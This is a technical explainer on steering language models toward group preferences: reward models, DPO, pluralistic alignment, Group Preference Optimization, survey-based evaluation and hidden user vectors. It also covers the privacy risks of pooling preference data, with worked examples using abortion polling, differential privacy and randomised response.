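# Steering language models to group preferences, and the privacy costs of pooling user data

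## What does it mean to steer a language model towards a group?

Steering a language model towards a group means getting it to answer as a particular set of people would, or in the way those people would like. The set can be a country, a party's voters or a cluster of users with similar habits. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) counts any collection of agents as a group, down to an individual persona. Developers of large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first train them to continue text, then train them further on people's judgements of which answers are better, usually merging everybody's judgements into one standard. Steering towards a group generally requires records of what its members prefer, which can expose their politics, beliefs and habits.

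In January 2026, for example, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 US adults whether abortion should be legal, and 60% said it should be legal in all or most cases (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026, *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*). Views differ widely by party. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 36% say it should be legal and 63% say illegal, compared with 84% and 15% among Democrats and Democratic leaners (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Views on abortion by party identification, 2026*).

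A model with one standard treats the question the same way whoever asks. It may list the arguments, decline to take a side, or lean one way. If a developer steers it towards Republicans, it could give the answer that most Republicans give, with their reasons. Or it could answer "legal" about 36% of the time, as a random draw of Republicans would. Both count as steering, but the difference matters to the third of Republicans who disagree with the majority. Party labels also leave out much of what people think. Hartig and colleagues found that two-thirds of Republican men want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, compared with 58% of Republican women. A third of all Americans said that two statements often taken as opposites both describe their views at least somewhat well: that the decision belongs solely to the pregnant woman, and that an embryo is a person with rights.

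Researchers use polls like this one to test models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from US opinion polls on topics from abortion to automation. They compared the answers given by models of that time with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

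### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Most preference training starts from preference pairs. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, say a three-sentence and a two-page explanation of how mortgages work, and a hired annotator or a user picks one. The developer stores the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose". These labels are less clear-cut than those in a mathematics dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may pick a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. According to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, project managers and clients, rather than annotators, often decide which values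 take priority.

To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

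Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero.

A reward model estimates these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, which is a language model with a layer added on top that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Because this uses only choices between answers, annotators don't have to rate any answer on an absolute scale.

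The older of the two common training routes then uses reinforcement learning. The language model $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts $\pi$ towards answers with higher scores, in small steps. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

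where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

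Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut around the reward model. The best possible solution to the objective above has a known form: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Read backwards, this formula gives the reward that any tuned model implies, namely $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry only looks at differences between two answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model and the preference pairs:

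$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers sampled during training. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call DPO a standard method and note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service offers it.

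### One reward for everybody

Neither formula has a place for who made the choice. Suppose 60% of users always prefer the short explanation of mortgages and 40% always prefer the long one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way reproduces the vote share on each pair. The fitted gap $d$ between short and long therefore satisfies $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives

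$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of the short answer, for everybody. The 40% get a reward model that ranks their two options the wrong way round.

Optimisation can then make matters worse by letting a fairly narrow majority determine almost all of the model's output. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, the solution formula from the DPO derivation, with a gap of 0.41, gives odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1 for a short answer after training. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model writes short answers 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, which penalises departures from the starting model much less, it writes them 98% of the time.

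The number 0.41 is also ambiguous. The same gap would appear if everyone leaned slightly towards short answers and picked them six times in ten. One compromise answer would then serve everyone tolerably, whereas in the divided population it fails two people in five. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to standard training, which treats disagreement as noise around a single shared taste and so averages over preferences that fall into separate clusters.

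Information about how strongly people prefer an answer can also be lost. Suppose the short-answer camp's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 with a short answer and 0.9 with a long one, while the long-answer camp's is 0 with a short answer and 1 with a long one. Always giving long answers would then yield an average satisfaction of 0.94, compared with 0.6 for always giving short ones. But if people reliably choose the answer they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly, short answers still win the vote 60 to 40.

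Minorities generally bear more of the error. In the mortgage example, the fitted probability of 0.6 is off by 0.4 for the majority and by 0.6 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90%, the minority's error grows to 0.9. Li and colleagues show that this pattern holds whenever two groups of unequal size differ. They also concede that a single standard is reasonable for things most people want, such as factual accuracy and safety. In the mortgage example, both groups presumably want the arithmetic to be correct.

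*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses an extreme example to show how much it can help to tell groups apart. Half of users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average of 1/2, however it mixes the two answers, while a policy that knows each user's type achieves 1. The paper also tests a group-aware method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. It measures distortion, which is the satisfaction that the best fixed mix of options would give a group divided by the satisfaction the group actually gets, so 1 is a good score and higher is worse. The worst-served group averaged 1.28 under a method that ignored groups and 1.08 under the group-aware method. The ratings came from real people,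 but choosing among four coffees is very different from writing free text about a subject like abortion. The gain also depends on how much the group labels reveal about preferences. The paper proves that when they reveal nothing, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee already available without groups.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A developer who decides to respect disagreement has to define what "respect" means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the terms that researchers still use, and the abortion question shows how those terms differ.

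Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. If asked about abortion, it would set out the arguments for legal abortion in all cases, most cases, few cases and no cases, perhaps noting how much support each position has. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad choice produces false balance.

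Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a stated perspective, group or value when asked to. If a user asks for the view of someone who holds that an embryo has full rights, the model bases its whole answer on that premise. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also lead to stereotypes. A request for "the Republican view" can easily return a caricature that leaves out the 36%.

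Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in a stated population do. When representing Republicans, it would answer "legal" in about 36% of runs. This suits a social scientist piloting a survey better than a user who wants advice, because the advice could change from one run to the next. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

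A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others. A model that always answers "illegal" for Republicans states their majority view correctly but gets their distribution badly wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses invented numbers to show that a model can match a whole population perfectly and still be badly wrong about groups within it. With Pew's figures, a model that swapped the parties would have 84% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in favour of legal abortion. If the two parties were equally large, its overall figure would be 60%, exactly the national result.

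Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask anyone who claims pluralism to specify whose answers define success. In their review of work up to October 2026, 29 papers pursued one of the three aims and measured it against real people. Those papers yielded 38 combinations of an aim with a type of population, of which 18 involved distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism. This imbalance matters for privacy because matching a group's distribution, or checking that a model represents the group faithfully, requires data tied to that group's members. An Overton answer can be built from a list of positions, without any record of who holds which.

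Personalisation is closely related to steering towards a group, but the literature disagrees on how closely. Sorensen and colleagues list it among the applications of steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate but related field with its own test of success. The second view seems more useful here, because a group model estimates what a set of people prefer and a personalised model estimates what one user prefers. If a user is known only to be Republican, the group estimate gives roughly a one-in-three chance that she thinks abortion should be legal. A personalised system would try to find out her view from her past choices or her own description of herself. It could be right about every user and still be useless for describing Republicans as a whole if its users were unrepresentative of them. It also needs a history linked to each user, whereas a group model can work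 from choices labelled by group.

### Why developers pool the data

Most groups supply too little data for the obvious approach of training a separate model for each. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say that a separate model for a single user typically needs thousands of data points, as well as the resources to train and store it. Hardly anyone will complete thousands of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues describe the same shortage for groups, since there are many groups and little data for each.

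The way out is to borrow from other people. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that tastes, however varied, are mixtures of a small number of common ingredients. They write the reward of user $i$ as a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^{j}\, \phi^{j}(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi^j$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $\lambda_i^j$ are specific to each user. One function might roughly track brevity and another warmth, but the learned functions need not have such clear meanings. The system learns the functions from many users' choices, each linked to the identity of the user who made it. It then needs to estimate only a handful of weights for a new user, and 10 to 20 well-chosen questions are enough. In a trial with real users, the adapted answers beat the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. Li and colleagues' system instead stores a component shared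 by all users and a personal offset for each known user, and new users get only the shared component.

Borrowing only works if the records keep some link to a person or a group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) states that when users carry no labels and each may give only one comparison, they cannot be sorted into clusters with rewards of their own. The method of Brodkey and colleagues needs only one comparison per user, but it also needs to know which groups the user belongs to. Their bound on the error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of its members in the sample. A developer therefore needs a sample 50 times as large to reach the same bound for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up half. This gives developers the strongest reason to collect more data when they steer towards small groups, which also have the most to gain from steering.

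### Membership inference, federated learning and differential privacy

A model trained on many people's pooled judgements may carry traces of individual records. Researchers often test for such traces with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was used to train a model. An attacker who knows a prompt and its two answers might check whether the model favours one answer more strongly than it would if it had not been trained on that pair. If everyone in the training set was a patient at one clinic, for example, a correct guess can itself cause harm by revealing that the person behind the record was a patient there.

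In federated learning, each participant, which may be a phone, a hospital or a whole community, keeps its records and trains on them locally. It sends only model updates or scores to a server, which combines them and returns an improved shared model. Keeping the raw choices off the server does not by itself limit what someone could work out from the updates.

Differential privacy does set such a limit. The US standards agency NIST, in a notice on NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The definition compares two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$, such as a training run with added noise, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible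 outputs $O$

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

This means that changing one record cannot make any outcome much more or less likely. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, and a smaller value gives stronger protection but usually requires more noise. The term $\delta$ allows a small additional change, and many simple methods can set it to zero. Whoever writes the guarantee decides what counts as a record. It can be a whole preference pair with its text, only the choice between the two answers, or everything that one person ever contributed, and the same $\varepsilon$ gives quite different protection in each case.

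Jiang and colleagues express the bound in terms of an observer's beliefs, for the case where the secret is which of two answers somebody chose and $\delta$ is zero. Whatever the observer believed beforehand, seeing the output can multiply their odds for either answer by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An observer who starts at 50% can therefore become at most 52% certain at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73% certain at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the limit is 99%, so the bound offers little protection.

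The simplest procedure that meets the definition is randomised response, which *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a 1965 paper by Warner. Before a choice leaves the user's hands, a random draw decides whether to report it truthfully or to report the opposite. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability of a truthful report for preference labels:

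$$\Pr[\text{true choice reported}] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the system reports a user's true choice with probability 0.73 and the opposite choice with probability 0.27, so every user can plausibly deny the recorded choice. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^1 \approx 2.72$, as the definition requires.

The group's overall preference can still be estimated from the noisy reports. If 60% of users prefer short answers, the expected share of reports in favour of short answers is $0.6 \times 0.73 + 0.4 \times 0.27$, or about 55%. An analyst who knows the flipping rate can work back from 55% to 60%. Training on the noisy labels as though they were genuine gives a reward gap of about 0.19, instead of the 0.41 that the true votes would give. Even with the correction, the noise means that an equally precise estimate takes nearly five times as many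 people. With 10,000 users, the corrected share has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 100 users, the error is about eleven points, which is too large to say with any confidence which kind of answer the group prefers.

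## How can a model learn a group's preferences from a few examples?

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, estimates a group's views on many questions from its answers to 15 or 20. It relies on correlations between opinions. If most members of a group want stricter gun laws, for instance, a pollster could make a fair guess at their views on climate policy. GPO trains a small model, called a preference predictor, to make such guesses. The predictor learns these correlations from groups that have answered hundreds of questions, and it needs no further training for a new group.

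### Inside the preference predictor

GPO first joins a question to one of its possible answers and passes the result through an ordinary language model, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. The average of these lists, called an embedding, represents that question and answer. A question with four options gives four embeddings $x$. Each comes with a score $y$, which in a survey is the share of the group that chose the option, so the four scores add up to 1. GPO doesn't change the language model itself. Using only the last token's numbers instead of the average lowered the alignment score, a measure explained below, from 0.946 to 0.903.

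Each round of training picks one group at random and splits its data into context points and target points. For each context point, the predictor receives the embedding and the score. For each target point, it receives the embedding with a zero in place of the score, and must predict the actual score. All the options of one question go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the predictor could work out a missing share by subtraction. The number of context points varies between rounds, so the predictor also trains on groups about which it has little information.

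Write $C$ for the context points with their scores, $T$ for the target points and $\theta$ for the predictor's adjustable numbers. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many groups and many ways of splitting their data:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in T} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, C\big)$$

The loss is small when the predictor gives high probability to the group's actual scores. The sum treats each target separately, given the context. Zhao and colleagues also tried letting the predictions depend on one another and saw no noticeable improvement.

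The predictor is a tiny transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, with six layers. Language models attach a position encoding to each token because word order affects meaning. The order of a group's survey answers doesn't matter, so GPO leaves these encodings out, and shuffling the context doesn't change the predictions. Without positions, however, nothing would link each score to its answer, so GPO joins each embedding and its score into a single token.

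The other change is to the attention mask, which sets the tokens that each token can draw on. Context tokens can draw on one another, but target tokens can draw only on the context, so a mistake on one target can't spread to the next. Across three ways of dividing the groups, this design reached alignment scores of 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a standard transformer.

To adapt GPO to an unseen group, a developer gives it the group's context points, and it returns predictions without using the group's name. When Zhao and colleagues added an embedding of a description such as "lives in the Northeast", the scores fell slightly in all three settings. They suspect that a small network, unlike a language model, lacks the general knowledge that would make a description useful. GPO can thus model a group that has no ready label, such as the patients of one clinic, as long as somebody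 has recorded who belongs to it.

The predictor gives each possible answer a score. A developer can use these scores to steer a language model, either by having it write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or by using the predictor as the reward model in PPO. A later federated version trains the predictor while each group keeps its own records.

### Two surveys and a score

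Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on two survey datasets, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. They used 500 OpinionQA questions on which Americans often disagree, with answers from 22 groups defined by region, education, sex, ideology, income, party, race or religion. GlobalOpinionQA combines Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with the World Values Survey. It has 2,554 questions and covers 138 countries, of which they used 14 to save computing time.

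The alignment score is the average similarity, over a set of questions, between two distributions of answers. In OpinionQA most options have a natural order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the score for each question takes account of it:

$$\text{score for one question} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many people would have to change their answer and by how many steps. The invented example below has four options and two predictions, each assigning a tenth of the group to the wrong option.

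| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Prediction A | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Prediction B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Prediction A misplaces a tenth of the group by one step, so the distance is 0.1 and the score is $1 - 0.1/3 \approx 0.97$. Prediction B misplaces the same number of people by three steps, so its distance is 0.3 and its score is 0.90. In general, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the real and predicted running totals. The real totals after each of the first three options are 40%, 70% and 90%, and prediction B's are 30%, 60% and 80%, so the three gaps of 0.1 add up to 0.3.

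High scores are easy to get on this scale. In the example, a blind guess of 25% for every option scores 0.83. A small gain near the top can therefore be a large improvement. For instance, a rise from 0.88 to 0.94 halves the distance to a perfect score of 1.

The options in GlobalOpinionQA generally have no such order, so the score there uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance measures how far two distributions lie from their average and does not depend on the order of the options.

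### What GPO gained, and over what

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments with two 2023 language models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B chat, both far weaker than current ones. They trained the predictor on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, giving it 15 context examples per new group with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2. They compared the predictor with seven other methods.

| Method | How it works | Result on OpinionQA |
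|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | Gives every option an equal share | Reference point |
| Unsteered model | Asks the language model without naming a group | Alpaca about equal to a uniform guess, Llama 2 below it |
| Steered prompt | Describes the group in the prompt | Some improvement |
| Few-shot prompt | Puts the group's answers to other questions in the prompt | Worse than the unsteered model |
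| Per-group fine-tuning | Trains a copy of the model on each group's examples | Better than prompting |
| Per-group reward model | Trains a scoring model on each group's examples | Worse than per-group fine-tuning |
| In-context fine-tuning | Trains the language model on many groups to make use of examples | Second to GPO |

GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA, averaged over both language models and all three splits. In-context fine-tuning, the most similar method, took about 4.7 times as long to train on the same graphics card because it has to adjust a language model with billions of parameters. For Nigeria, GPO's predictions improved with fewer than ten examples.

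Each "example" in these tests is a percentage calculated from everyone in the group who took the survey, so GPO needs only a few questions but may still need many respondents. If only 50 members answered, a reported share of 50% has a standard error of about seven points, and that error is carried into the predictor's input. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a group defined by age, gender and religion together may have far fewer respondents than one defined by gender alone.

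The training groups had also answered the same questions that the new groups were tested on, so the predictor could learn how Americans in general respond to a question and then adjust for each group. Per-group fine-tuning had no access to this information. The 22 groups also overlap. A wealthy Republican man belongs to three of them, so a "new" group probably includes many people whose answers were already in the training data. In-context fine-tuning had the same advantages and still did worse, which suggests that GPO's design helps. But none of the seven baselines simply repeats the training groups' average answer, which would have been a useful test of how much the design contributes.

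Zhao and colleagues also applied GPO to individuals. They drew 100 people from each of 15 surveys and took 30 answers from each person, using 12 as context and 18 for testing. GPO predicted people's choices more accurately than the other methods across the 15 surveys. They fine-tuned a separate model for each person on only one survey, because doing so for every participant was impractical.

A larger study, *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025), indicates where such accuracy comes from. It used the answers of 76,000 OpinionQA respondents, divided in the same way as in GPO's test on individuals. Random guessing gets 28% right. Language models fine-tuned on demographic details alone got about 50% right for people outside the training data. Fine-tuned models that also received eight of a person's earlier answers reached 57%, while the same small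 models without fine-tuning reached 38% to 46% with such examples in the prompt. A much smaller network also reached 57% using only people's demographic groups and the options they had chosen, without the text of the questions. A few answers from a person therefore add something to what their demographics predict. The wording of a question seems to add little once many people have answered it, but it is needed to predict answers to a new question.

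### Training on whole answer distributions

GPO can't do anything for a group that has not answered any questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, addressed that case by training the language model itself. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions from two US survey programmes and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers. The prompt names the group and asks the question, and training pushes the model's probabilities for the options towards the group's real shares $p_H$:

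$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\right]$$

With the two distributions in this order, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is large whenever the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. This discourages the model from putting all its probability on the majority view.

Suh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on OpinionQA, whose questions they had kept out of the training data. Predicting equal shares for every option gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the actual answers. A fresh sample of the same respondents gave 0.031, which is about as close as any method could get. Llama 3 70B, the strongest model they tried, scored 0.138 with a prompt that named the group and 0.166 when the prompt also included five example questions with their results. Fine-tuning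 reduced its distance to 0.094, closing about two-fifths of the gap between the best prompt and the fresh sample.

The improvement carried over to groups missing from the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B closed an average of 45% of the gap for four such age groups, nearly as much as for groups in the training data. Adding more data brought diminishing returns. A quarter of SubPOP produced about three-quarters of the gain, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

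The two approaches suit different groups. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about Republicans or people over 65, so a label can help steer it toward their preferences. The training data includes nothing about the patients of a particular clinic, or about a cluster of users who happen to like terse replies, so a developer has to collect preference data from them to use as examples.

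### How far prompting has caught up

Prompting did badly in the GPO and SubPOP experiments partly because of how the researchers asked. In all but the SubPOP test with example questions, they had the model answer as a member of the group and measured the probability it gave each option. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models do much better when asked to state the percentages. In August 2026, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks on 59 questions about the economy. When asked for percentages, Claude Opus 4.6 put an average of 14% of answers under the wrong option, compared with 27% for a uniform guess. Smaller chat models that played individual respondents misplaced 37% to 46% and made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are. Claude Opus 4.6 was not tested on role-playing, so it may or may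 not exaggerate these differences too.

Models have also improved. *SimBench* scores predictions over 20 datasets, giving 0 for a uniform guess and 100 for a perfect match. It tested 45 models, none newer than early 2025. The best scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Predictions got worse when the prompt specified a group, by about ten points for groups defined by how religious they are but by only one point for men and women.

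*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models and expresses their accuracy as a number of poll respondents. A model is worth 27 respondents if its predictions are, on average, as good as a poll of 27 randomly chosen members of the group. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model tested, was worth 27 respondents across twenty US groups and 246 poll questions from October and November 2026, after its training had ended. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 27 people typically misses by about nine percentage points.

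The figure rose to 163 respondents, or a typical error of about four points, when the prompt included the real result for the whole population. Most of this gain comes from a simple correction. Suppose a model predicts that 52% of Americans and 30% of Republicans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. If the true national figure is 60%, the model was eight points too low overall and probably too low for Republicans as well. Subtracting its predicted gap of 22 points from the true figure gives 38%, close to the 36% that Pew found. This correction alone raised Claude Fable 5.2's figure from 27 respondents to 116.

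The same study tests a simple baseline that the GPO experiments lacked. It uses the overall result as the prediction for every group, without any model. Across the twenty groups, this baseline is as accurate as a survey of 15 respondents. For men and women, whose views differ little from the average, it is as accurate as a survey of 179 respondents, far more than any model matches without real data.

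Including real answers to other questions in the prompt also helps. For the population as a whole, Claude Fable 5.2 went from 31 respondents to 39 with three real results and to 45 with ten. In both earlier studies, such examples had made predictions worse or barely changed them. The models are stronger now, but the source of the examples also matters. The five examples in the SubPOP tests came from other surveys. Bang and colleagues also found almost no benefit from other pollsters' recent results, but results from the same survey helped every model they tried.

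Whether fine-tuning still helps depends on what a developer wants to predict. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. Given the national result, the model correctly predicted the direction in which a group differed from it 84% of the time, level with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On questions with new wording, the Claude models were clearly more accurate. Imam founded the company that sells the fine-tuned model, so the result favouring Claude is more credible than the tie. A preregistered study, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), found that prompting a model without fine-tuning ranked questions by their average answer as well as two fine-tuned models did. Fine-tuning did help predict which questions would produce the widest spread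 of answers, which is the harder part of distributional pluralism.

None of these comparisons includes GPO, so they don't show how its predictor would compare with a 2026 model. But for well-known groups and public questions, the case for collecting a lot of group-labelled data looks weaker than it did in 2023, because an overall result, which doesn't reveal who holds which view, now helps a lot in predicting a group's preferences.

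That conclusion doesn't hold for every group. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on a sample of OpinionQA questions but only 13 on GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries with a smaller presence online. The figure of 79 may be inflated, because both datasets are public and the model may have seen the results during training. On the General Social Survey, a widely cited US study, it was worth 345 respondents, which Bang and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation.

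### From survey answers to written ones

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO only on multiple-choice questions in English, which is a narrow basis for a method meant to steer chatbots. They note that a survey's language may affect the results, especially for people who normally speak another language, and that a survey may not represent the whole group. They also describe, but did not test, a way for the predictor to handle written answers by comparing several drafts in pairs and keeping the one that wins most often.

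*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPO on preference pairs from real conversations. The pairs came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of preferences. GPO predicted which of two replies a user preferred with 54% to 58% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 55% to 56% on PRISM, compared with 50% for random guessing. A language model given no information about the user reached 54% to 57% on Chatbot Arena and 52% to 54% on PRISM.

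The test was hard because Ryan and colleagues had deliberately kept pairs on which automated judges disagreed, and the typical Chatbot Arena user had supplied only seven pairs. A choice between two long replies also gives much less information than a survey percentage, since the user may have liked the facts, the tone or the length. Even so, the results give little reason to expect the gains on surveys to carry over to conversation. Current models also have trouble predicting preferences between chatbot replies. When Bang and colleagues asked twelve models how people would choose among four replies, each model predicted about as well as a group of between 5 and 14 human annotators.

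Even if a model predicts a group's ratings well, text written to get high predicted ratings may not represent the group faithfully. Checking this takes separate tests.

Zhao and colleagues warn that GPO will learn a group's harmful preferences as readily as its harmless ones, and that steering towards a group may undo some of a model's safety training. They also note that answers tailored to a group could help someone persuade its members to do something unethical, or show them how. Such misuse is easier because adaptation needs little data. An organisation that already has a trained predictor needs only the group's answers to a short questionnaire, which a pollster, an advertiser or a political campaign may already have.

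## What if nobody says which group a user belongs to?

Developers often don't know which group a user belongs to. Users may decline to say, and the differences that matter, such as a taste for terse replies, may not match any group listed on a form. A system can instead look for types of user in the choices people make, much as a shopping site recommends products by comparing customers' purchases. According to *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), some of these methods infer a hidden description of each user, while others learn several reward functions and adjust how much weight each one gets.

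### A hidden vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which gives each user a hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents what the user's choices have in common. VPL doesn't need group labels, but it does need data that identifies which choices came from the same person.

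Two networks are trained together. An encoder estimates the vector from a few preference pairs that the user has already answered. A reward model takes the vector as an extra input when it scores new answers, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. Since a few choices may fit several kinds of user, the encoder returns a probability distribution over vectors, with a mean and a spread for each number in the vector.

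In each step of training, VPL takes some of one user's pairs as context $C$ and predicts the user's choice in another pair. It minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the hidden vector, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is the prior, a bell-shaped distribution that describes a user about whom the system knows nothing.

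The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with $z$ added. It is small when the vector helps the reward model predict the user's choice. The second term, weighted by $\kappa$, grows as the encoder's output moves away from the prior. This keeps different users' vectors in the same region and discourages very confident estimates based on little evidence.

VPL's Pets dataset has two kinds of simulated user. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but one kind prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. If the two kinds are equally common, the best a shared reward model can do is score dogs and cats equally. It then gives each choice a 50% probability, so its loss on every dog-cat pair is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

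Now suppose the vector $z$ is a single number, and the encoder places dog people near $+1$ and cat people near $-1$. The reward model can score a sentence about dogs at $2z$ and a sentence about cats at $-2z$. Each user's preferred animal then scores about 4 points higher than the other. The model gives each user's real choice a probability of 98%, and the loss falls to about 0.02. Scores for birds and rabbits needn't depend on $z$.

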